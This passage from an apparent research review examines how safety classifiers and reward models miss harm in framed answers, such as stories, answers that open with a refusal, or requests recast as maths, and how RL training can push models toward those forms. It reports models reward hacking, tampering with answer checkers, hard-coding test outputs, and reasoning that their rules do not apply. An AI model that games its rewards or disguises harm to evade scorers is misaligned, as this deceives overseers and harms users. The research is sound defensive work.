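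We would expect those signals from a reward model that relies on vocabulary and tone, but an accurate reward model might use them too. *SAFER* tests the effects of editing the training data, not of rewriting an answer. Measuring the same features on a harmful answer and on a story that describes the same method would show whether the signal for harm remains when the form changes. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists length and variety of vocabulary among the shortcuts that reward models may learn, and turning an answer into a story usually changes both.

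Tone alone seems to affect verdicts less than a claim about what the answer is. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou and colleagues separated commentary, such as disclaimers, from additions that made a new claim, such as a refusal or a course setting. Commentary changed 2.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7 percent of Llama Guard 4's, while additions with a claim changed 6.2 and 5.3 percent.

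None of these studies shows that guards have learned to treat stories as safe. An audit like the one for refusals could test this by counting how many stories in WildGuardMix are labeled harmful. If almost none are, training would have rewarded a guard for labeling stories safe, as it did with refusals.

### Judging the request instead of the answer

A guard that judges only the request would give the same verdict to every answer to it. Lenin and colleagues provide the clearest test of this. Their English guard, HaloGuard 2.0-0.8B, receives the request as context and scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word). All the figures come from the developers.

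The guard's first training set had 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe. Only 3,122 of the unsafe answers, or 2.2 percent, had any safe text before the harm. So for almost every unsafe answer, the correct output was "unsafe" from the first token, when the guard had seen little except the prompt. The developers conclude that the guard could do well by judging the prompt.

The request alone can't have been quite enough to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, though. The set had 264,059 answers to prompts in its harmful category, so at least 45 percent of those answers were safe. The guard had to use something from the answer too, and the opening words would often have been enough because they usually show whether an answer refuses.

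To find out how much of the answer the guard used, the developers built 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt, an unsafe answer whose harm begins partway through, and a safe answer that never becomes harmful. The guard's verdicts were:

| Answers flagged | Pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe answer (correct) | 46 | 13.9 |
| Both | 152 | 45.8 |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4 |
| Only the safe answer | 0 | 0 |

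In 86 percent of pairs, the guard gave both answers the same verdict, as it would if it judged only the prompt. The timing of its flags also suggests this. When it flagged an unsafe answer, it typically did so about 40 tokens before the harmful passage began. In a later version, 37.4 percent of false alarms came within the first three tokens.

The zero in the last row suggests that the guard used the content of the answers, though the prompt had much more influence on its verdict. Lenin and colleagues also treat the zero as evidence that the guard ignored the answers, because a guard that read them would sometimes get a pair backwards. But a guard that ignored them could separate a pair only by accident, and would favor the unsafe answer about as often as the safe one. This guard favored the safe answer in all 46 pairs it separated, which is practically impossible by chance.

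The developers' early attempts to correct this failed. In one, they relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. In another, they used matched pairs whose safe and unsafe answers came from different language models. Accuracy on the matched-pair test rose from 13.9 to 88 percent, but F1 on ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16. The guard had probably partly learned to recognize which model wrote the answer.

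The final corrective set has 106,043 answers, 52,761 safe and 53,282 unsafe. Each safe answer has an unsafe counterfactual, which the same model wrote for the same prompt with similar vocabulary and length, so the only consistent difference should be whether the answer provides harmful help. About half of the unsafe answers begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. A separate judge checked both labels in every pair.

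The developers trained a copy of the guard on this set, then averaged each of its parameters with the original's. They averaged the two because the trained copy had become worse at the benchmarks. In an earlier round, such a copy got a macro F1 (the average F1 across six English benchmarks) of 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the original guard. It relied less on the prompt shortcut, but its scores were so close together that no single threshold separated safe from unsafe answers well.

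Averaging restored the spread of scores and raised macro F1 to 83.6, but it also brought back part of the fault. In another early comparison, the averaged model detected 47.6 percent of harm that began partway through an answer, compared with 72.6 percent for the corrected copy.

Across the six benchmarks, the released guard has 912 false alarms instead of 1,465, and its false negative rate fell from 30.2 to 19.5 percent. On WildGuard's test set, however, the false negative rate rose slightly, from 28.7 to 30.1 percent. F1 still rose by 13 points there, entirely because of fewer false alarms, but reducing false alarms doesn't stop a policy from being rewarded for harmful answers.

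Lenin and colleagues don't report a matched-pair result for the released guard, and the 88 percent comes from the version with the flawed pairs. The rise in F1 is therefore only indirect evidence that the guard's output now depends on the answer. The rise may also be somewhat inflated, because the developers seeded some of their corrective examples with the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks, although they screened out copies and near-copies of the test answers.

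Guards judging the request instead of the answer can't explain every failure. In *Know Thy Judge* and *Style Over Substance*, only the answers changed, so the verdict of a guard that judged only the request would not have changed. That explanation fits better when an innocent-looking request for a thriller produces a story containing a working method for causing harm.

### A different standard for fiction

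A scorer may detect a harmful method in a story and still pass the story because its rules, or the labels it was trained on, are more lenient toward fiction. If so, changing the rules should change its verdict.

The written rules for judging answers vary. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses a judge with explicit instructions to count harmful content in fiction, role-play or hypotheticals as unsafe. *SentGuard* (2026) uses a template that limits the judgment to the answer. Some rules are hard to apply consistently. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to disregard harmful content in the request, but also to call an answer unsafe if it directly responds to an unsafe request. A story without a usable method could be safe under the first instruction and unsafe under the second.

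Differences in standards explain a substantial share of apparent errors. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard, they attributed 18.1 percent to disagreements over policy and 19.4 percent to wrong labels, with some overlap. They applied their own rules, so another developer might divide the errors differently.

GPT-4o-mini's improvement under new instructions only partly fits this explanation. The old instructions already classified a refusal followed by operational detail as unsafe, so GPT-4o-mini had probably been relying on the response's opening despite those instructions.

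For a trained guard, the distinction depends on its training data. If annotators saw harmful stories and labeled them safe, the guard learned a lenient standard. If the data contained no harmful stories, the guard may have learned a shortcut instead. It could give the same verdicts in either case, but relabeling would fix only the lenient standard, and correcting the shortcut would require new examples.

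### Why a benchmark can hide the fault

Developers often test a scorer on data collected in the same way as its training data. WildGuard's test set, for example, is a part of WildGuardMix that its developers held back from training. A shortcut that works on one part of a dataset usually works on the other. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) describes a general pattern in which shortcuts help on test data that resemble the training data and fail elsewhere.

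Counts from WildGuardMix and GR-Train show that a test could miss the problem almost entirely. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are safe. In GR-Train, 19,636 of 19,750 refusals are. On refusals in a test set with the same proportions, a scorer that treated every refusal as safe would have an error rate of zero or 0.6 percent. But if a policy began half of its harmful answers with a refusal, that scorer would miss half of them.

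Feng and colleagues measured a slightly higher F1 for WildGuard than for Nemotron Safety Guard on WildGuard's own test set (75.9 compared with 74.0). Anyone choosing between them by F1 would pick WildGuard, even though it is nearly seven times as likely as Nemotron to change its verdict when a refusal sentence is added.

Benchmarks for reward models have similar problems. In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues noticed that every correct mathematics answer in RewardBench presents its result in one format and every wrong answer in another. When they swapped the formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95 percent to 73 percent. Of the seven score-giving reward models they tested, the one that was originally most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

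*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on only the first 40 or 50 percent of each answer scored about as well on RewardBench as those trained on full answers. A high RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would notice a harmful method near the end of a story.

HaloGuard's 88 percent shows that a model can use one shortcut to pass a test designed to expose another. The developers noticed this because scores on a second set of benchmarks hardly changed.

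Recognition fails because the training data lacks counterexamples. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes the same fault in models trained to resist hidden instructions in their input. Their training data contained no harmless text that looked like an attack, so training never penalized them for rejecting text because of how it looked. A safety reward model needs training examples of both harmful answers in forms that usually look safe and harmless answers in forms that usually look dangerous.

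### Why scorers may share errors

Scorers trained on similar data can acquire the same shortcut even if different teams build them. WildGuard and the reward models in *SAFER* were both trained on WildGuardMix, which is also the source of much of PolyGuardPrompts. Feng and colleagues also found the refusal shortcut in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't disclosed what their training data contains. Smaller models were usually more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

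A second scorer helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. If two scorers each miss 20 percent of harmful stories and their errors are independent, only 4 percent of those stories will get past both. If they rely on the same shortcut, the figure could be as high as 20 percent, and the second scorer would add nothing. Real pairs probably fall in between, since the course preface that misled Llama Guard 4 had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. The overlap therefore has to be measured for each pair. Agreement between two scorers is weak evidence that an answer is safe unless tests have shown that they fail on different answers.

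## When does training push a model towards a form that the scorer misses?

Training pushes a policy towards a form that the scorer misses only if the scorer rates harmful answers in that form as safer than they are, and gives them a higher reward than the refusals they compete with. The policy must also write such answers occasionally, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy has produced. A scorer's gap on stories, for example, has no effect on a policy that never writes them. Finally, other parts of the training, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, must not outweigh the gain in reward.

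Scorers that miss some harmful answers are easy to find. Even on an ordinary test set, a safety judge described in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Whether training pushes a model towards the answers a scorer misses depends on the reward, the policy and the training settings.

### What a missed answer earns

The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe, helpfulness multiplied by safety, makes the incentive easy to calculate. These are invented scores for three answers to the same harmful request:

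| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h · s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Plain harmful answer | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Harmful answer in a framing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

The framed answer is less convenient than the plain one, so its helpfulness score is lower. Its reward is still nearly twice the refusal's, because the scorer mostly misses the harm.

Training can favor the framed answer even when the scorer partly detects the harm. With a helpfulness score of 0.7, the framed answer gets a higher reward than the refusal whenever its safety score is above 0.43. A safety score of 0.45 would rate it as more likely harmful than safe, and a benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 would count that as correct. But the answer's reward would still be 0.315, slightly more than the refusal's. A false negative rate can therefore understate the incentive to produce framed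 answers.

The quality of the refusal matters just as much. If clearer reasons and more useful alternatives raised a refusal's helpfulness score from 0.3 to 0.6, its reward would be 0.60, and the framed answer would need a safety score above 0.86 to beat it. A story without a usable method could also score slightly higher than the harmful version, with a reward of 0.57 if h = 0.6 and s = 0.95.

### Rewarding refusal or safety alone

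Other rewards rank the same three answers differently:

| Reward | Refusal | Plain harmful answer | Harmful answer in a framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness × safety | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.56 |
| Safety score alone | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 1 for a refusal, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward counts only safety, a framed harmful answer can at most tie with a refusal, and only when the scorer misses the harm completely. This fits the Qwen Team's first training run, in which the model ended up refusing nearly everything. But a policy that rarely refuses initially may produce groups of answers with no refusals. In those groups, the framed answer scores 0.8 and the plain one 0.05, so training could push the policy towards the framing before it has learned to refuse.

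Rewarding a model only for refusing removes its incentive to disguise a full answer as a story, but the reward then depends on detecting refusals correctly. An answer that opens by declining and then supplies the method could earn full reward, and JailbreakBench's automatic labels show that a classifier can also mistake harmful role-play for a refusal. Rewarding refusal on every prompt would make the model useless for ordinary work, so a developer would have to limit this reward to requests already known to be harmful.

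Penalizing refusals to avoid that outcome brings the incentive back. For example, the second reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* caps the score of a refusal at −5. All the training prompts came from harmful categories, so the penalty applied even to appropriate refusals. The Qwen Team wanted the model to find safe answers that weren't refusals, and the reward does favor those. But it scores a harmful answer that the guard misses the same way, so that answer would outscore every refusal unless the helpfulness model scored it below −5.

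### How one answer changes the policy

Suppose the policy writes seven refusals, each with the invented reward of 0.30, and one framed harmful answer with the invented reward of 0.56. The group mean is 0.3325 and the standard deviation is 0.086. GRPO gives the framed answer an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38, so the update makes the framing more likely and refusals less likely. If the eighth answer had been a plain harmful one, it would get −2.65 and each refusal would get +0.38.

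The size of the reward gap doesn't affect the result of this calculation. One answer that outscores seven tied ones always gets +2.65, the square root of 7, whether it leads by 0.26 or by 0.01. In practice, the scores of refusals vary a little, so a tiny lead would be lost in the noise, but a moderate lead could produce nearly as strong a push as a huge one.

The same arithmetic gives a rough threshold for scorers that catch a form only some of the time. If a framed answer scores above the refusals when missed and below them when caught, each miss pushes the model towards the form as strongly as each catch pushes it away. While the form is rare, training therefore favors it only if the scorer misses it more than half the time. In *Know Thy Judge*, the HarmBench classifier missed 36 percent of harmful stories and ShieldGemma missed 70 percent, so by this threshold only training with ShieldGemma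 would favor stories.

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate on the benchmark would understate how often it misses harmful stories during training, because a scorer's misses aren't random. If it misses harmful gothic stories but catches harmful thrillers, training reinforces the gothic stories and discourages the thrillers. The policy then writes more gothic stories, so the classifier misses a larger share of the policy's stories than of the benchmark's.

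The push towards a form weakens as the policy uses it more. If a group has four refusals and four framed answers, the refusals get an advantage of −1 and the framed answers get +1. If all eight answers are framed and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer pushes the policy towards the framing or back towards refusing.

### Whether the policy ever tries the form

*Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of models that deliberately avoid trying certain behaviors during training, explains that a policy that always gives the same answer can't discover one with a higher reward. For safety training, the question is how often a policy would have to write harmful answers in some form for training to reinforce that form.

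A hypothetical run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step, 40 percent of them harmful, and eight answers to each prompt, would produce 3,840 groups of answers to harmful prompts, or 30,720 answers. If the policy writes a form that the scorer misses once in 1,000 answers, the form appears in about 31 groups, roughly one every ten steps. Each appearance makes the next one more likely, so the true number would be higher. If the policy writes the form once in 100,000 answers, the form has a 74 percent chance of never appearing in the run. Writing 16 answers to each prompt instead of eight would reduce that chance to 54 percent.

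These figures explain why two policies trained with the same flawed scorer can behave differently. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, observed this in a task unrelated to safety. Models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle but could also tamper with the puzzle or with the code that checked their answers. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper.

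The researchers then fine-tuned the other six models on about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 of the examples, about 1.2 percent, contained an exploit. Most of the six models now began exploiting the checker within 100 steps, and one did so on 96 percent of test puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever did, so a few examples of exploits don't always lead a model to exploit the checker.

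The exploits got into the fine-tuning data because the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the check, and the check was flawed. A developer who filtered fine-tuning examples with the same guard that later supplied the reward would have a similar problem. The filter would remove most plain harmful answers but keep those in forms that the guard misses, so the policy would already have been trained on some answers in those forms when reinforcement learning began.

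However, how often a policy uses a loophole at the start of training doesn't reliably predict how soon the loophole will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and measured the step at which at least half of a policy's answers used one. Some policies that used a loophole more often at the start took longer to reach that point than policies that had rarely used it. Changing the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of answers per prompt also changed when policies reached it, and repeated runs with identical settings differed. More answers per prompt could make it happen earlier, as the exploration arithmetic would suggest.

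In one of their environments, policies could pass the visible tests either with a wrong general solution or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. At the start of training, wrong general solutions were fairly common and hard-coded outputs much rarer, but hard-coded outputs eventually became dominant. A developer who looked only at the most frequent errors before training would have overlooked the hard-coding.

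Deng and colleagues also found that starting with easy problems led to earlier exploitation than many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come late, when a policy that has found a loophole writes few correct solutions to compete with it. The equivalent in safety training would be prompts for which the policy has no good harmless answer, so only a curt refusal competes with a harmful answer framed as, for example, fiction or code.

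The prompt often supplies the form, so the policy doesn't have to discover it through exploration. The Qwen Team's training prompts included adversarial ones, which disguise a harmful request, and a policy asked for a story will naturally write one. Such prompts are useful for teaching a model to resist disguises. But if the scorer misses harm in stories, every group of answers to these prompts is also a chance for the policy to learn to give harmful answers as stories.

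### What a drift penalty can prevent

When training subtracts a drift penalty of strength β from the reward, there is a simple formula for where an ideal run would end. For two kinds of answer,

final odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

The reward gap between the framed answer and the refusal in the invented example is 0.26. If those are the only two kinds of answer the policy gives, the share of framed answers at the end would be:

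| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Starting share 1 in 1,000 | Starting share 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 181 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 442,000 | 99.8% | 82% |

A strong penalty keeps a rare form rare, but a moderate reduction in β is enough to let it spread to most answers. The last column overstates the danger, because the formula assumes that training eventually samples every possible answer. A real run would probably never sample a form that starts at one in 100,000 answers.

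The table may be too optimistic for GRPO, which usually divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged. In the group with seven refusals, the standard deviation is 0.086, so dividing by it in effect makes the penalty about 12 times weaker. Groups of identical refusals have the opposite effect, because their advantages are zero and only the penalty acts on them. The net effect depends on how often the form appears.

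The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats limiting a policy's drift from its starting model as a central defense, because scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the kind of text the scorer learned from. It also warns that weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward. A drift penalty is least useful against forms that the starting model already uses. If that model often writes fiction, staying close to it won't stop the policy from writing fiction. The penalty also slows the learning of refusals, so a developer can't just make it as strong as possible.

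### An experiment that rewarded harm in one form

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the largest possible gap by deliberately rewarding harmful answers only when the request was rewritten as a mathematics problem. They were studying whether training a model to have a good character protects it against later training with a bad reward.

The model being trained was gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Each training step used 64 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. Half of the prompts were harmful, and the rest were ordinary chat or borderline requests. Every request appeared twice, once in plain wording and once as a formal exercise with variables and constraints.

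An LLM judge compared each final answer with the plain version of the request and gave it up to five points for coverage and up to five for usefulness. The reward was the total divided by ten, but the researchers reversed the sign for plain harmful requests. A complete answer therefore earned −1 when the request was plain and +1 when it was mathematical. Under the judge's grading rules, a bare refusal of the mathematical version would earn about 0.1.

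The researchers tested the policy on 313 harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The policy answered each one three times, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the harm in the answers from 1 to 5. A request counted towards the harmful rate if its average rating was at least 3, the level of a serious non-violent crime.

Before training, the harmful rate was 8 percent for requests rewritten as mathematics and zero for plain ones. The rate for the mathematical versions rose to 82 percent after 60 steps and 92 percent after 120. The first 60 steps included only 960 groups of answers to harmful mathematical prompts, a quarter of the number in the invented run above, but the policy needed little exploration. If the starting rate of 8 percent also held for the training requests, about one of the 16 harmful mathematical prompts in each step was already getting a seriously harmful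 answer.

The researchers also tested forms absent from training. The harmful rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as programming tasks, but barely rose for plain requests or for those set in a narrative scene or introduced as hypothetical. The penalty on plain harmful answers can explain why the model kept refusing plain requests. But training did not penalize harmful answers to narrative or hypothetical requests, so the behavior seems to have stayed close to the rewarded form without a penalty keeping it there. A developer who tested this model only with plain or narrative requests could have missed the problem.

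Character training only slowed this down. Khursheed and colleagues first taught copies of the model a written constitution with five rules, using synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. One rule forbade helping anyone cause serious harm. In some runs they also replaced the helpfulness judge with one that checked answers against the constitution, except on the harmful mathematical prompts, where harm still earned the reward. The harmful rates on mathematical requests, in percent, were:

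| Model | Reward on the other prompts | Before | 60 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Helpfulness | 8 | 82 | 92 |
| Character-trained | Helpfulness | 0–1.4 | 51–71 | 85–91 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Constitution | 8 | 67 | – |
| Character-trained | Constitution | 0–1.4 | 16–32 | 57–73 |

The ranges cover models trained on three versions of the constitution, which gave different reasons for the same rules, and the reasons made little difference. A model trained on a constitution without the rule about harm was at 59 percent after 60 steps, within the range of the others, so that rule did not cause the slower learning either. Part of the explanation may be that the character-trained models rarely gave harmful answers at first, so the reward had fewer of them to reinforce.

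In a control run, the researchers replaced the harmful mathematical prompts with harmless ones and kept everything else the same. The character-trained models' harmful rate rose only to about 8 percent, the rate at which gpt-oss-20b had started. The reward for harmful answers therefore caused most of the change, rather than the extra training.

The models' written reasoning also changed, although the reward never depended on it. After 120 steps, the character-trained models argued before 92 percent of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply. One called a shiv "just a small weapon". gpt-oss-20b argued this before 34 percent of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification at all. Showing the character-trained models the constitution again reduced their harmful answers in all 12 runs tested, but most of the effect of the training remained. They had evidently learned to interpret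 the rules narrowly rather than forgotten them. Their reasoning is therefore a possible warning sign for developers who read it during training.

The model didn't need a starting rate of 8 percent for training to have this effect. In a further run, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the mathematical wording with an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to the 313 test requests, with or without this paragraph. After 150 steps, it gave them to 96 percent of requests with the paragraph and under 1 percent without it. Partway through training, it also gave harmful answers to up to a third of the requests without the paragraph. This suggests that the policy first became more compliant in general, then learned from the penalty to comply only when the request had the rewarded form.

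Training didn't necessarily create the behavior from nothing, even though the starting count was 0 out of 313. The true rate could have been as high as 1 percent, and the judge gave partial credit to partly useful answers. The policy also earned rewards for fully answering borderline requests with the same opening paragraph, so it could approach harmful answers in small steps. A real safety reward may allow similar steps, since a continuous score also rewards answers that are slightly more helpful and only slightly less safe.

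These experiments are good evidence that a policy quickly learns to exploit a reward gap tied to a form and mostly keeps the behavior within that form. They don't show that a policy would find such a gap unaided. The researchers chose the form and put it in half of the prompts, so the policy never had to try different ways of writing to find it. The form was also in the request, whereas the gaps measured in stories and translations concern the answer. The reward changed sign by a fixed rule, while a real scorer catches some framed answers and misses others. Khursheed and colleagues call the set-up "very contrived". They tested only one model, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

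Their second experiment comes closer to showing a model find a loophole unaided, though in programming. They trained gpt-oss-20b for 50 steps on coding tasks whose tests it could pass without doing the work. On one benchmark of separate tasks that no honest solution could pass, its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The model had to find those loopholes itself, but a test file that it can read and edit is much easier to probe than a safety scorer that returns only a number.

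## What happened when models were trained against safety classifiers?

*Jev-as-a-Reward* provides the most direct evidence. Lee, Moon and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, against safety scorers and tracked the harmful answers the scorers kept missing.

The researchers' main scorer was Jev, a commercial judge that outputs a probability instead of text. They gave it the prompt and the policy's answer, asked a yes/no question about whether the answer meaningfully helps cause harm, and told it to disregard any claims in the answer about its own safety. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability of harm. For borderline and ordinary prompts, it was one minus the probability of a refusal, so the policy could not maximize its reward by refusing everything.

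Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. About 40 percent of the prompts were harmful, so each run produced roughly 30,700 answers to harmful prompts. The researchers did 23 runs, varying the scorer, the form of the reward and the strength of the optimization.

### Share and amount

A confident miss here is a harmful answer to which Jev gives a harm probability below 7 percent. Before training, the researchers set this cutoff at the loosest value for which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95 percent accurate on 100 test answers. An operator might send less certain verdicts to a stronger judge, but a confident miss would go through unchecked.

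Finding confident misses during training requires a second judge. Lee and colleagues used two reference judges, Qwen3Guard 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to score the policy's answers without influencing the reward. They calculated two measures from these scores. What they call the gate-pass rate is the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed, counting an answer as harmful if the reference judge flagged it. The passed-harm rate is the number of these passed harmful answers as a share of all answers to harmful prompts.

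The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 1,000 answers to harmful prompts at each stage:

| Stage | Harmful answers | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Late, with concentration | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Late, with escape | 60 | 24 | 40% | 2.4% |

In the second row, training has removed 72 percent of the harm that the scorer catches and 60 percent of the harm that it misses. The scorer therefore misses a larger share of the remaining harm, but less harm in total. In the third row, the policy also gives fewer harmful answers than it did early on, but more of them get past the scorer. The paper calls this pattern "escape", and it is what we would expect if a policy learns to use a form that its scorer misses.

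The researchers compared the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299. They counted a change as significant if its 95 percent interval, calculated by resampling the prompts, excluded zero.

### The scorers' errors before training

Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers in WildGuard's test set, or 11.2 percent. It did not confidently flag any harmless answers. The researchers then set cutoffs for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard that left each uncertain about as many answers as Jev. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 harmful answers and WildGuard missed 33.

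The classifiers missed many of the same harmful answers. Of the 30 that Jev confidently missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. Adding Llama Guard 3 as a second check would therefore only have halved Jev's confident misses. If the errors had been independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would have shared only about three.

A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29 harmful answers on the same test and agreed with the old version on 98 to 99 percent of answers, so the update didn't fix the weakness. Raising the confidence cutoff to 99 percent reduced the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed to 1.9 percent, but it also left Jev uncertain about 63 percent of all answers, which a stronger judge would have had to review.

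Lee and colleagues also added opinions, claims of authority and claims of safety to the end of harmful answers. These additions changed at most 1.7 percent of Jev's "harmful" verdicts and none of the confident ones. They didn't test answers that begin with a refusal, which later became more common in a training run with WildGuard.

### Training on Jev's probability

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward on harmful prompts. With Qwen3Guard as the reference, the amount of confidently passed harm fell in all eleven runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent of answers to harmful prompts. Harmful answers of all kinds fell proportionally more, from 10.3 to 3.0 percent, so the share of harmful answers that were confidently passed rose from 14.3 to 18.1 percent. With gpt-oss-120b as the reference, the amount of confidently passed harm fell in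 ten of the eleven runs.

Most of the runs therefore resemble the second row of the invented table. The policy produced fewer harmful answers of both kinds, but those that Jev could detect declined faster than those it couldn't.

However, the reward gave models little incentive to write harmful answers that the classifier would miss. On harmful prompts it scored only safety, and the runs that also scored helpfulness did so only on borderline and ordinary prompts. None of the eleven runs tested a reward that can score a missed harmful answer higher than a refusal, such as helpfulness multiplied by safety, so their good results don't carry over to such rewards.

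### A reward of 0 or 1

The same judge gave a worse result when the researchers rounded its verdict. Answers with a harm probability below 50 percent got a reward of 1, and the rest got 0. The table gives the amount of confidently passed harm on Llama in percent, early and late in training, for the two runs with each reward:

| Reward on harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard as reference | gpt-oss-120b as reference |
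|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44; 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev's probability, helpfulness score on other prompts | 1.25 → 0.47; 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41; 0.84 → 0.45 |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 2.41 → 3.93; 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98; 1.49 → 2.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | 1.67 → 2.71; 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.03 → 1.17; 1.41 → 1.29 |
| Jev's probability, GPT-4o-mini's verdict if Jev is unsure | 1.58 → 2.59; 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.03 → 1.11; 0.92 → 1.19 |
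| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21; 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01; 1.18 → 1.54 |

When Jev's 0/1 verdict was the reward, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points under the Qwen3Guard reference. These were the only significant increases under that reference in all 23 runs. Because both came from the same reward, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose a group contains seven refusals, each with a harm probability of 1 percent, and one harmful answer that the classifier missed, with a harm probability of 5 percent. Under the probability reward, the refusals get 0.99 and the missed answer gets 0.95. This small difference gives the missed answer an advantage of −2.65. Under the 0/1 reward, all eight answers get 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward does not discourage the missed answer.

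If the group instead contains four harmful answers that Jev misses and four that it catches, both rewards favor the missed ones. Either reward can therefore push a policy from harm that Jev catches to harm that it misses. The probability reward then still favors refusals, although the signal is noisier than in this example because refusals don't all get the same score. The 0/1 reward stops distinguishing between answers once they are all on the safe side of the threshold.

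The training records fit this account. When Llama was trained with Jev's 0/1 reward, all eight rewards were identical in 92 percent of the harmful-prompt groups, compared with 70 to 75 percent when it was trained with Jev's probability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty automatic checkers in reinforcement learning, notes that GRPO with 0/1 rewards amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its errors.

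Lee and colleagues add that the 0/1 reward gave the remaining groups an oversized signal, because their rewards had a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.06 when the reward was the probability. That part of the explanation is less convincing because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of the difference before the update. According to the paper's appendix, these runs included that division.

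The researchers tried Jev's 0/1 reward only on Llama. GPT-4o-mini's 0/1 verdicts raised the amount in both Llama runs and lowered it in both Qwen2.5 runs, but not significantly for either model. Rewards with three or five levels would help show whether the detail lost in a 0/1 reward causes the problem, but nobody has tested them in this setting.

The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts. In the two runs with Jev's 0/1 reward, it was 5.2 and 6.7 points on those prompts and 1.1 and 1.2 points on all others. But health prompts were only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so the others account for about two-thirds of the overall increase. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss-120b showed no significant change on the health prompts.

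HarmBench, a standard benchmark, would not have revealed the problem. Llama originally gave harmful answers to 28.7 percent of HarmBench requests. After training with Jev's 0/1 reward, the rate fell to 16.3 and 16.7 percent in the two runs, which looks like a moderate success. With Jev's probability as the reward, it fell to 4.0 and 15.3 percent.

Not every run improved steadily. In one that used only GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, Llama gave harmful answers to 73 percent of HarmBench requests after 100 steps and 1.7 percent after 200. In another, which used GPT-4o-mini only when Jev was unsure, the rate was 51 percent after 100 steps and 2.7 percent after 200. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. They did only two runs per reward, which is a small number given how much the rate can change within a run.

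### A probability reward that failed

A probability reward doesn't always prevent exploitation. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability an LLM judge gave that the solution was right. The judges saw the solution but not the correct answer.

Before training, Wang set a cutoff for each judge at which it accepted 80 percent of correct solutions, then measured how many wrong ones it accepted. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of wrong solutions accepted had risen by late in training from 16 to 47 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, from 28 to 76 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 27 to 89 percent for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The policy had not become better at mathematics. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, acceptance of the policy's solutions to new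 problems rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent.

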